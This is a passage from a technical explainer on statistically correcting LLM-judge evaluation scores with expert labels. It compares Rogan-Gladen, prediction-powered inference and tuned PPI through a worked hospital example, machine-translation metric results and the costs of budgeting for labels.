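| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 | Command A |
| Czech to German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 | Command A |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 | WMT version |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 | WMT version |
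| English to Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 | WMT version |
| English to Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 | Unclear |
| English to Korean | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 | Unclear |
| English to Maasai | 7.9 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | Unclear |

The automatic scores ranked the WMT version higher every time. People clearly agreed in three cases and clearly disagreed in two. A developer relying on the automatic scores would have made a serious mistake only in Egyptian Arabic, but would have had no warning of it.

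Systems often produced standard Arabic when the task called for Egyptian, and most of the metrics did not detect this. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in the automatic ranking for this language pair, but people scored it 3.2 out of 100. In the preliminary ranking's separate scores, the GPT-4.1 judge did better than the other measures. Like people, it preferred Command A to the WMT version and put Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Command A above Shy-hunyuan-MT. All three trained metrics got both comparisons wrong. Although the GPT-4.1 judge got them right, it still greatly overestimated Shy-hunyuan-MT's quality, giving it 75 out of 100.

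WMT (2026) announced that it would not publish a preliminary automatic ranking that year and would have people rate every system except obviously broken ones. To make this affordable, it planned to collect fewer and fewer ratings for weaker systems as the evaluation went on. The change protects good systems that automatic metrics score too low, which might never have reached human raters under the 2025 rules.

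The 2026 edition also tested automatic evaluators against its human ratings. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces some of the results. The best LLM judges scored about 0.92 on ranking whole systems, where 1 is perfect, and about 0.74 on a separate measure of how well they tracked differences between individual translations. A simple count of shared character sequences scored 0.89 on ranking systems, ahead of xCOMET-XXL, the trained metric Shy-hunyuan-MT had optimised for in 2025, at 0.82. Metrics may become less useful as developers optimise for them, though these figures alone cannot establish the cause.

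The choice of judge can still decide which model ranks first when scores are close, as Tencent's own comparisons show. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranks first among all the models tested on the main score, which averages the scores from two judges, a Qwen model and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself. On a second LLM-based score, from an OpenAI model, Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranks fourth, less than one point behind.

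## Correcting judge scores with expert labels

The hospital cannot publish its judge's figure of 78.5% as the assistant's pass rate, but it can correct the figure with fairly few clinician labels. Suppose clinicians rate a random sample of 200 drafts for $4,000. The judge has rated these drafts too, so they can serve as a calibration set. If the sample matches the full set of drafts, the judge passes 133 of its 140 acceptable drafts and 24 of its 60 unacceptable ones. The two main corrections use these counts differently.

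### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Rogan and Gladen published their method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. The method starts from the familiar link between the judge's score and the truth:

judge's pass rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

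Solving for the true rate gives the estimator:

true rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the hospital this is (0.785 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55, or 0.70. If the hospital knew the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly, the 95% margin of error would be only 2.1 points. It has to estimate them from 140 and 60 drafts, and the variance formula includes the resulting uncertainty:

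variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Here p is the judge's pass rate on n drafts, θ is the true rate, q1 and q0 are sensitivity and specificity, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable drafts in the calibration set. The three terms in the brackets are 0.000034, 0.000360 and 0.000166. Their sum divided by 0.55² is 0.00185, which gives a standard error of 4.3 points and a margin of 8.4 points.

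The 60 unacceptable drafts account for 64% of that variance and the judge's 5,000 ratings for only 6%. Even with unlimited judge ratings, the margin would be 8.2 points. Dividing by 0.55² also more than triples the variance. The margin grows without limit as the net detection rate (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) approaches zero. The correction would have been meaningless for the judges at Meta that once had a rate of −0.022.

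### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does not need the two error rates. It takes the judge's average score on all the drafts and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones:

PPI estimate = judge's pass rate on all drafts − average of (judge's verdict − clinician's verdict) on labelled drafts

If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the error is +1 on the 24 drafts the judge wrongly passes, −1 on the 7 it wrongly fails, and 0 on the other 169. The average error is 17/200, or 0.085, so the estimate is 0.785 − 0.085 = 0.70.

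Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance, where m is the number of labelled drafts:

variance = p(1 − p)/n + (variance of the error)/m

The error has a variance of 0.155 − 0.085², or 0.148. The total is therefore 0.000034 + 0.000739, and the margin is 5.4 points. With the 200 labels alone, the margin would be 6.4 points, because the clinicians' verdicts have a variance of 0.21. PPI is more precise here because the judge's errors vary less than the verdicts.

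When the assistant is good, the same judge can make the estimate less precise. If 98% of the drafts were acceptable, the clinicians' verdicts would hardly vary, but the judge would still wrongly fail one good draft in 20. The judge would then add mostly noise, widening the margin from about 1.9 points with the labels alone to about 3.3 with PPI, although the PPI estimate would still be unbiased.

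### The tuning weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, dealt with this problem by adding a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge can move the estimate:

tuned estimate = clinicians' pass rate on labelled drafts + λ × (judge's pass rate on all drafts − judge's pass rate on labelled drafts)

The term in brackets shows whether the labelled sample looks easier or harder to the judge than the full set. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. Any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased when the labelled drafts are a random sample, because the term in brackets then averages zero. The weight that minimises the variance is:

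λ = (covariance of the two verdicts) / [(1 + m/n) × variance of the judge's verdicts]

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the weight is based on how much more often drafts are acceptable when the judge passes them than when it fails them. Of the drafts the hospital's judge passes, 84.7% are acceptable, compared with 16.3% of those it fails, a difference of 0.684. Dividing this by 1.04 to allow for the limited number of judged drafts gives a weight of 0.66.

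*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows algebraically that Rogan-Gladen fits the same formula, with a weight of one divided by the net detection rate. For the hospital, that weight is 1/0.55.

| Method | Weight on the judge | Standard error, points | 95% margin, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician labels alone | 0 | 3.2 | ±6.4 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.66 | 2.6 | ±5.1 |
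| PPI | 1 | 2.8 | ±5.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.82 | 4.3 | ±8.4 |

A correction can remove bias and still lose precision if its weight is too large. Suppose that, by chance, the judge passes 81% of the labelled drafts, 2.5 points more than in the full set. In samples like this, the clinicians' pass rate is on average about 1.7 points too high (2.5 × 0.684). Tuned PPI lowers the estimate by 1.6 points and PPI by 2.5, but Rogan-Gladen lowers it by about 4.5. Rogan-Gladen assumes that the whole difference reflects a larger difference in quality, which the judge's errors have shrunk, but part of it is random error by the judge. These overcorrections cancel out over many samples, but the hospital has only one sample. For this judge and assistant, any weight above 1.32 gives a wider margin than ignoring the judge.

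The formulas treat the 200 labelled drafts as separate from the 5,000 judged ones. If the 200 come from the 5,000, the margin for Rogan-Gladen falls to 8.1 points and the other margins barely change.

Each of these margins is too wide for some decisions. If the hospital requires a pass rate of 75% for release, the assistant probably falls short under tuned PPI, which gives a range of 65% to 75%. Under Rogan-Gladen, which gives 62% to 78%, the assistant could meet the requirement or miss it.

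### How far the guarantee goes

With the best weight, the variance is the labels-only variance multiplied by 1 − ρ² × n/(n + m), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the clinicians'. The multiplier cannot exceed 1, so the variance of tuned PPI cannot be higher than that of labels alone. The hospital's correlation is 0.61, which makes the multiplier 0.64.

However, a team has to estimate the best weight from its own labels, and the guarantee holds only when it has enough of them to do this well. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the effect of errors in the weight. For normally distributed scores and an unlimited supply of judge ratings, tuning the weight with m labels helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(m − 2), which is 0.07 for 200 labels and 0.24 for 20. The hospital's correlation is well above both thresholds. Pass-or-fail verdicts behave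 similarly, though the exact threshold differs.

With few labels, the stated margin of error is a bigger concern than the lost precision. When a team uses the same labels to set the weight and estimate the pass rate, the usual formula always gives a narrower interval than labels alone, even if the true error is larger. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein data with predictions that correlated at 0.81 with the truth. With 20 labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from labels alone. The team can fix this with cross-fitting, which uses each half of the labels to set the weight for the other half and averages the two results. This removes the bias and widens the intervals to better reflect the true error.

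Tuned PPI has also worked in practice with few labels. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated how many of the first four results of a product search were relevant. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's ratings of 60,000 searches to 30 human-labelled ones cut the standard error by 21%, from 4.45 to 3.50, similar to the hospital's 20%. Rating only 3,000 searches gave nearly the same standard error. Claude 3 Haiku reduced the standard error to 3.86 and cost $79, compared with $946 for Sonnet.

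Divekar then used 100 human labels and 8,400 judged searches to rank three versions of a live search system. A trial with real users confirmed the ranking, and the winner raised daily sales by about 4%. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since a random ranking of three versions would be right one time in six. The judge's uncorrected scores did not separate the versions, probably because any imperfect judge's errors shrink the differences between scores. Divekar instead attributes this to a bias that inflated all three scores similarly, but a uniform bias would leave the differences intact.

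### Two papers that favour different methods

Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan-Gladen, while Chen and colleagues recommend tuned PPI or equivalent methods. Their mathematical results are compatible, but each group focuses on a different risk.

Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs under evaluation. They prove that ordinary PPI then has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. For pass-or-fail verdicts, tuned PPI has a lower variance still, the lowest possible without further assumptions. Two other methods match it in large samples. One is maximum likelihood, which finds the true rate and error rates that best fit all the data. The other multiplies the share of acceptable outputs among the judge's passes by the judge's pass rate, then adds the corresponding product for its fails.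 For the hospital, this is 0.847 × 0.785 + 0.163 × 0.215, or 0.70 again.

In simulations with 2,000 outputs and 20 to 200 labels, all the corrections gave intervals with coverage close to or above the intended level. Tuned PPI's intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than ordinary PPI's. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as tuned PPI's.

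Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They gave the methods 10% of the votes as labels, along with verdicts from GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits. The true win rates were all near 50%. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide with tuned PPI, 35 to 44 with ordinary PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen, which is too wide to be of much use in estimating a win rate.

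This test supports tuned PPI over Rogan-Gladen, but it doesn't support using these judges. The 41 to 49 labels alone would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide by the standard formula, narrower than any of the corrected intervals. The judges' net detection rates were only 0.14 to 0.46, so their scores could add little information to the labels.

Lee and colleagues found the same weakness with Rogan-Gladen. They estimated the Chatbot Arena win rates of six models, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the human votes for calibration. The correction removed most of the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95–99% of 100 random splits. But none of the seven judges they examined, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for Rogan-Gladen to be more precise than the human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.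 If sensitivity and specificity are equal, Rogan-Gladen cannot beat labels alone at any true rate unless both exceed about 85%. The hospital's judge would need a specificity of about 74%, up from 60%.

The reason to use Rogan-Gladen is that it can correct judge scores even when the calibration set has a different mix of good and bad outputs from the test set. A different mix need not change the judge's sensitivity and specificity, but it does change the judge's average error. Lee and colleagues simulated this by holding the true rate at 50% in the test data and varying it from 25% to 75% in the calibration data, while keeping the judge's error rates constant. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased, but PPI and the method that averages by verdict did not. Chen and colleagues leave such shifts to future work.

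### How the choice of labels affects each correction

Teams building a judge often give the calibration set a different mix on purpose, because they want enough bad outputs to measure the judge's specificity. The next table shows what each method would estimate on average for the hospital, where the true rate is 70%.

| How the hospital chose its 200 labelled drafts | PPI | Averaging by verdict | Rogan-Gladen |
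|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 100 that clinicians accept and 100 they reject | 61% | 57% | 70% |
| 100 that the judge passes and 100 it fails | 79% | 70% | 92% |

In the second row, the judge's average error is 17.5 points instead of 8.5, so PPI subtracts too much. Rogan-Gladen is not generally safer, as the third row shows. Choosing drafts by the judge's verdict over-represents the drafts it failed, which makes its specificity appear to be 85% and its sensitivity 84%. Averaging by verdict is still correct because it uses only the share of acceptable drafts within each verdict.

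Neither kind of selection matches the common practice of searching for suspicious drafts. If the search found mainly blatant failures and the judge caught 80% of them, Rogan-Gladen would estimate a pass rate of 78%, leaving almost all of the bias in place. Teams that select outputs for labelling at random, with known but unequal probabilities, can weight the labels to correct the imbalance. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also points to versions of PPI for non-random labelling. For a final claim, the simplest solution is to label a new random sample of the outputs that the claim covers. Tuned PPI is then the better choice.

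Rogan-Gladen is more useful for monitoring a system when new labels aren't available every week. Suppose the assistant's true rate falls from 70% to 60%, the judge's error rates stay the same, and the hospital reuses its old random sample of 200 labels. The judge's score falls to 73%. On average, Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 60%, PPI gives 64.5% and tuned PPI gives 66.4%.

Even so, Rogan-Gladen is only slightly more accurate than PPI in this case. Its root-mean-square error is 5.1 points, all from chance, while PPI's is 5.3, mostly from bias. For smaller drops, PPI would usually be closer to the true rate despite the outdated labels. But PPI's 95% interval doesn't account for the bias, so after a ten-point drop it would contain the true rate only about 64% of the time. A hospital that needs a reliable margin of error should therefore prefer Rogan-Gladen here, or buy new labels.

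The Rogan-Gladen correction still assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues note that differences in length or style between the sets could change these rates, and suggest correcting short and long outputs separately. This again reduces bias but makes the estimate less precise, because each group has fewer labels.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of maximum likelihood that restricts the judge's error rates to a range estimated from the labels. This adds some bias but makes the estimates more precise. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. For the hospital, a 9% reduction would lower the typical error from 2.6 points to 2.5. Estimating separate error rates for outputs on which the judge was more or less confident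 reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%, mainly when labels were scarce. The paper's theory covers only error rates fixed in advance, so only the experiments support using ranges estimated from the labels.

### Sharing a calibration set between two systems

Rogan-Gladen offers a tempting saving when a team compares two systems. If the judge's error rates are the same for both, the team can label the outputs of one and use those labels to correct both scores. The specificity terms then cancel in the subtraction:

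estimated difference = (difference between the judge's scores) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the error rates differ, this division magnifies the mistake. In the earlier example, a prompt that only made bad drafts more persuasive raised the hospital judge's score by 3 points. Correcting both versions with the old version's labels turns this into an apparent gain of 5.5 points. If the true rate also falls to 65%, the corrected comparison still shows a gain of 1.4 points.

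Fiedler demonstrated the problem with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. The benchmark's answer key supplied the true labels. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

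The next table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. Rogan-Gladen used labels for Qwen's answers only, while tuned PPI split the same number of labels between the two models' answers.

| Subject and judge | True lead | Uncorrected | Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | Tuned PPI, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
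| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |

In biology, the shared correction put Qwen, the weaker model, well ahead of Gemma 3, with an interval that excluded any lead for Gemma 3. The judge, Mistral Large, passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, so the uncorrected scores already favoured Qwen. Dividing by a net detection rate of 0.38 then increased the error from 17.5 points to 37.8.

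Even with separate labels, and twice as many of them, Rogan-Gladen gave Mistral Large a biology interval of −63.5 to +52.8. Tuned PPI got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval for Mistral Large excluded the true value. With judges this weak, tuned PPI relies mostly on the calibration labels, and the calibration questions may have happened to suit Gemma 3. Sharing labels does not avoid the problem either, because Fiedler proves that PPI can correct one model with another's labels only by using Rogan-Gladen's weight, which makes it the same estimator.

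Fiedler recommends checking how much the judge's net detection rate differs between the two systems. In biology the difference was −0.29 for Mistral Large and −0.35 for Gemma 4, and both intervals clearly excluded zero. In mathematics the intervals included zero, but the shared correction still reported a lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied. The check can therefore show that sharing a correction is unsafe, but not that it is safe. It also requires labels from both systems, so sharing saves much less labeling work the first time a team compares them.

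A judge's errors can also cancel by luck when it compares two models. On law questions, Mistral Large scored both models about 39 points too high, at roughly 70% instead of 33% and 31%, but its estimate of the difference was almost exactly right. A judge can therefore compare models accurately and still need its absolute scores corrected.

### What to report with a corrected score

Fiedler ends with a checklist for reporting. For the hospital, a statement that covers the points relevant to a single system could read:

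> Clinicians would approve an estimated 70% of the assistant's drafts (95% interval 65% to 75%). We used tuned PPI to combine an LLM judge's verdicts on 5,000 drafts with clinicians' verdicts on a random 200 of them. The judge passed 78.5% of the 5,000. On the labelled drafts, it passed 133 of 140 acceptable ones (sensitivity 95%, interval 90% to 98%) and failed 36 of 60 unacceptable ones (specificity 60%, interval 47% to 71%). The margin of error accounts for chance in which drafts were sampled. It does not cover clinicians' mistakes or future changes in patients' messages.

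Readers can use the uncorrected score and the counts to recalculate the estimate with another method. They also need to know how the team chose the labelled drafts and which version of the assistant wrote them, since an unsuitable set can produce a precise but wrong estimate. The interval has to include uncertainty from both the judged and the labelled drafts. A program can calculate it with the bootstrap, repeatedly redrawing both sets at random from the existing data and recomputing the estimate each time.

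A report that compares two versions should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each version, the difference between the versions' net detection rates with an interval, and whether the versions shared a calibration set. If both versions answered the same messages, the bootstrap should resample each pair of replies together.

When the net detection rate is low or differs clearly between versions, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the correction with the most favourable result. Choosing the correction method before seeing the corrected scores prevents this kind of selection.

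## How many expert labels to buy, and for which outputs

The hospital's corrected estimate cost $4,000 in clinician time and $100 in judge ratings. Any further saving has to come from clinician time, and it is limited by how closely the judge's verdicts track the clinicians'.

### The ceiling on savings

The sample-efficiency factor is how many times more expert labels a team would need for the same precision without the judge. Even with unlimited judge ratings, it cannot exceed:

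best factor = 1 / (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' on the outputs of the system under test. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves this limit for pass-or-fail verdicts when the team labels a random sample and wants an unbiased estimate. Tuned PPI approaches the limit.

For the hospital, r is 0.61, r² is 0.38 and the best factor is 1.6, so its 200 labels can give at most the precision of about 320 labels without the judge. If it wanted a margin of 3 points instead of 5, it would need about 600 clinician labels with the judge's 5,000 verdicts and about 900 without them. Using the verdicts would save $6,000, but the clinician labels would still cost $12,000.

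Large savings require very high correlations. A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.3, 0.7 gives 2.0, and 0.9 gives 5.3. Commey reports a typical range of 0.70 to 0.85 for LLM judges, which would give factors of 2.0 to 3.6. However, the relevant correlation is the one on a single system's outputs, which can be much lower. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* reports that in published applications of PPI to language models, the gain was rarely more than 50% and never reached 100%.

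The agreement rate predicts these savings poorly. The next table holds the sensitivity and specificity of the hospital's judge constant while the assistant improves.

| Acceptable drafts | Agreement with clinicians | r² | Best factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.5% | 0.38 | 1.60 |
| 90% | 91.5% | 0.29 | 1.41 |
| 98% | 94.3% | 0.10 | 1.12 |

Agreement rises while the saving in expert labels nearly disappears, and an unbiased judge with high agreement can save none. If clinicians accept 95% of drafts and a judge passes 95% of them at random, the two agree 90.5% of the time and the judge is unbiased, but its verdicts carry no information about which drafts are good.

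Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, found something close to this with a modern judge, GPT-5.2. It chose the better of two chatbot replies in 39,716 comparisons that people had already judged, and agreed with them on 68%. On the 5,360 comparisons involving one model, GPT-4-1106-Preview, agreement was 72% but the correlation was only 0.18. The best factor is then 1.03, so 100 human votes are worth at most 103. People preferred this model's reply 76% of the time, so a rule that always chose it would have agreed with them more often than GPT-5.2 did. Noise in individual votes may partly explain the low correlation.

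Xu and Sun used only some of the same judge's verdicts. They trained a classifier to predict, from the text alone, which comparisons GPT-5.2 and people would agree on, and applied the correction only to those. With 100 to 500 human votes, this gave lower errors than PPI or tuned PPI in every setting they tried. But training such a classifier requires comparisons that people have already judged, which a new project does not have.

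### When the judge is no better than the system

Teams often want to evaluate a new system that is at least as capable as any available judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that a judge can then reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most a factor of 2. This holds when the judge's agreement with experts is at least 50% but no higher than the system's pass rate. The theorem treats these two rates as comparable measures of ability, which makes most sense when judging an output is about as hard as producing it.

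The reason is that expert verdicts still vary among outputs to which the judge gave the same verdict. Suppose that in one such group, the expert verdict differs from the group's most common one on a share e of outputs. The variance of expert verdicts in that group is e(1 − e), which is at least e/2 because e is at most one half. Across all outputs, the remaining variance is therefore at least half the error rate of the best guess a team could make from the judge's verdicts. Under the theorem's condition, that error rate is at least 1 − b, where b is the system's pass rate. The remaining variance is then at least (1 − b)/2, compared with b(1 − b) without the judge, so the judge reduces the variance by a factor of at most 2b. This limit is always below 2, and it is 1.4 for a system with a 70% pass rate.

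The hospital's judge does not meet the condition, since its agreement of 84.5% is well above the assistant's 70%. The limit of 2 does not apply to it, though its actual factor is still below 2. A more general version of the theorem covers judges that make fewer mistakes than the system. The limit is 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes and 10 if it makes a fifth as many. To cut its clinician labels by 90%, the hospital would need a judge that was wrong on at most 6% of drafts, and even that might not be enough.

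The paper's experiments suggest that the limit of 2 applies in more cases than the theorem covers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the researchers replaced the answer key with a judge model's answers. The best possible factor was below 2, often far below, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, they replaced experts' preferences with GPT-4's, and the factor came close to 2 for some models but did not reach it.

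A judge that gives a probability instead of a yes or no does somewhat better. When Llama 3.1 405B did this on MMLU, the factor rose for every model. It remained below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge. These models are now old, but the limit in the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the system it rates, so progress in both does not remove it.

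Exceptions include tasks that are much easier to check than to do, teams with plenty of past labels for training a specialised evaluator, and the many applications that run on cheap models a stronger one can judge well. The first exception might apply to the hospital's "contradicts the record" criterion, because comparing a draft with the record is probably easier than writing a good reply. The hospital should calculate r separately for each criterion.

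### What share of outputs to label

Judging more drafts reduces the error from which drafts the hospital happened to sample. Labelling more of them reduces the uncertainty about the judge's mistakes. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best balance for a fixed budget when the team labels at random and uses ordinary PPI, which subtracts the judge's average error:

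best share to label = √[(judge cost / expert cost) × E / (V − E)]

E is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the expert's, and V is the variance of the expert's scores. With pass-or-fail verdicts, E is the rate of disagreement. For the hospital, E is 0.155 and V is 0.70 × 0.30, or 0.21, so V − E is 0.055. The judge costs a thousandth as much as a clinician, so the best share is √(0.001 × 0.155 / 0.055), or 5.3%.

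The table shows several ways to match the precision of 200 clinician labels without a judge.

| Share labelled | Drafts judged | Clinician labels | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14,814 | 148 | $3,259 |
| 5.3% | 2,833 | 150 | $3,065 |
| 10% | 1,529 | 153 | $3,088 |
| 20% | 790 | 158 | $3,178 |
| 50% | 348 | 174 | $3,483 |
| No judge | 0 | 200 | $4,000 |

The best design saves 23% of the budget. The exact share hardly matters, since any share from 2% to 20% costs at most 4% more than the minimum. This helps because a team has to guess E and V from earlier labels. The hospital's original design, with 200 labels on 5,000 drafts, was close to the best. If the hospital also tunes the weight on the judge, the best share falls to about 4% and the saving rises to about 35%.

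The formula applies only if E is less than V multiplied by the expert's share of the combined price of one label and one judge rating. For the hospital that share is 99.9%, so in practice E has to be smaller than V. If the condition fails, the best policy is to label everything and not use the judge. If 90% of the hospital's drafts were acceptable, E would be 0.085 and V 0.090, and the saving would shrink to 4%. At 98%, E would be almost three times V and ordinary PPI would save nothing. Tuning the weight would still save about 26% in the first case and 8% in the second, so a team with a good system has more reason to tune.

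*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) gives a rule of the same form, which it calls the square-root allocation law. The paper divides the variance of the estimate into a part that shrinks with more judged outputs and a part that shrinks with more labels. At the best allocation, the labels' share of the variance equals their share of the spending. A team can check this after a first round of labelling, without knowing E or V. If labels account for a larger share of the variance than of the spending, the team should buy more labels.

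In Landesberg and Narayan's own example, with 50 labels on 1,000 prompts, labels accounted for about 90% of the variance but only about 44% of the spending. Under the law, the recommended share of outputs to label is 17% instead of 5%. That share is higher than the hospital's mainly because their labels cost only about 16 times as much as their judge's scores. At the hospital's prices, the same variances would give about 2%. Landesberg and Narayan stayed with 5% because it was cheap and still ranked pairs of systems correctly at least 94% of the time. However, GPT-5 supplied the "expert" scores, so the experiment does not show how well a small set of human labels would do.

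The law also applies when a team uses one set of labels to calibrate the judge for several versions. Each extra version adds judge fees but no labelling costs, so the best number of labels per prompt rises with the square root of the number of versions. This assumes the calibration is right for every version, which Landesberg and Narayan recommend testing with a few labels from each. One deliberately unhelpful version failed the test, with the calibrated judge scoring it 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

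### The price at which a judge pays

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, calculated how much a human label must cost before using an LLM judge saves money. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judged one another's answers on two hard multiple-choice benchmarks, which gave 56 pairs of judge and system on each. On MMLU-Pro, the text benchmark, the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairs, with break-even prices from about $0.09 to $21.55 per label. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, no judge reduced the number of labels needed, so none would have saved money at any label price.

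In the best pair, GPT-5.5 judged Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model. When the system under test was a strong model, GPT-5.5, which answered about 81% of the questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 5 judged its answers correctly 84% of the time, but using this judge would have required four times as many human labels as direct review.

These results are too pessimistic for a team that can label a random sample, because Choi and colleagues use the Rogan-Gladen correction instead of tuned PPI. Their formula gives the hospital's judge a factor of 0.71, which means that using it does more harm than good even if it is free. With tuned PPI, its factor is 1.6. The choice of correction matters just as much for GPT-5.5, which accepted 84.4% of correct answers and 40.2% of wrong ones on MMMU-Pro. Its overall accuracy implies that about 41% of the answers were correct. These figures give a factor of about 0.25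 with Rogan-Gladen and 1.24 with tuned PPI.

With tuned PPI, the hospital's judge saves money if a label costs more than about 17 cents, and a clinician's label costs $20. This excludes the cost of building the judge. The 100 to 200 labels that Husain and Shankar recommend for building one would cost $2,000 to $4,000, while the judge saves about $1,400 on a claim as precise as 200 labels alone would support. Building a judge for a single claim of this size would therefore lose money. The judge is worth having if the team already uses it during development or expects to make several such claims.

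### Labelling only what the judge passes

To save its clinicians time, a hospital might have them review only the drafts that the judge passed. They would then find 3,325 of those 3,925 drafts acceptable, or 85%, although the true rate across all the assistant's drafts is 70%. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. In medicine, it arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis only in patients whose screening test was positive.

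Labeling more of the drafts the judge passed doesn't help. Even if clinicians read all of them, they would know only that 3,325 of the 5,000 drafts are acceptable and 600 are not. The other 1,075 could all be good or all be bad, so the true rate could be anywhere from 66.5% to 88%. Choi and colleagues derive such bounds for any partly reviewed set of outputs. Ordinary PPI doesn't help either. On the drafts it passes, the judge can err only by accepting bad ones, and its average error there is 15.3 points. Subtracting this from the 78.5% pass rate gives 63%, which is below the 66.5% minimum.

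Sending clinicians only the suspicious drafts causes the opposite error. They would accept 16% of the drafts the judge fails.

A team can still label some kinds of output more often than others, provided it selects them at random with known probabilities and every output has some chance of selection. It then weights each label by the inverse of that output's selection probability. Suppose the hospital labels one in 50 passed drafts and one in ten failed drafts. On average, clinicians read 78.5 passed drafts and accept 66.5, and read 107.5 failed drafts and accept 17.5. The unweighted share of drafts accepted is 45%. With weights of 50 and 10, the estimate is 66.5 × 50 + 17.5 × 10 = 3,500 acceptable drafts out of 5,000, or 70%.

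The same weighting works with PPI, where it applies to the judge's error on each labelled output. The interviewed teams that sent experts all low-confidence outputs and a random sample of high-confidence ones could use this method if they recorded the sampling rate.

Very small sampling probabilities are almost as bad as zero. If the hospital labelled one in every 500 failed drafts, clinicians would read about two of them. Each would represent 500 drafts, so a single verdict would move the estimate by 10 percentage points.

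Public leaderboards face a harder version of this problem, because they choose which models to compare next partly based on earlier votes. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the platform would choose that pair of models at that moment, and combine the votes with an LLM judge's predictions. Without these weights, the pairs sampled most have too much influence, and a leaderboard can converge on the wrong ranking no matter how many votes it collects. A better judge reduces how much random sampling the platform needs, but Sargent and colleagues prove that with an imperfect judge some must continue indefinitely. In their simulations, the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53%.

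### Sampling within bands of judge scores

Stratified sampling is a simpler way to use the judge to choose which outputs to label. The team sorts all outputs by judge score and divides them into bands. Experts then label a random sample from each band, in proportion to the band's size, and the team averages their verdicts. The judge's scores affect only which outputs the experts see and don't enter the average.

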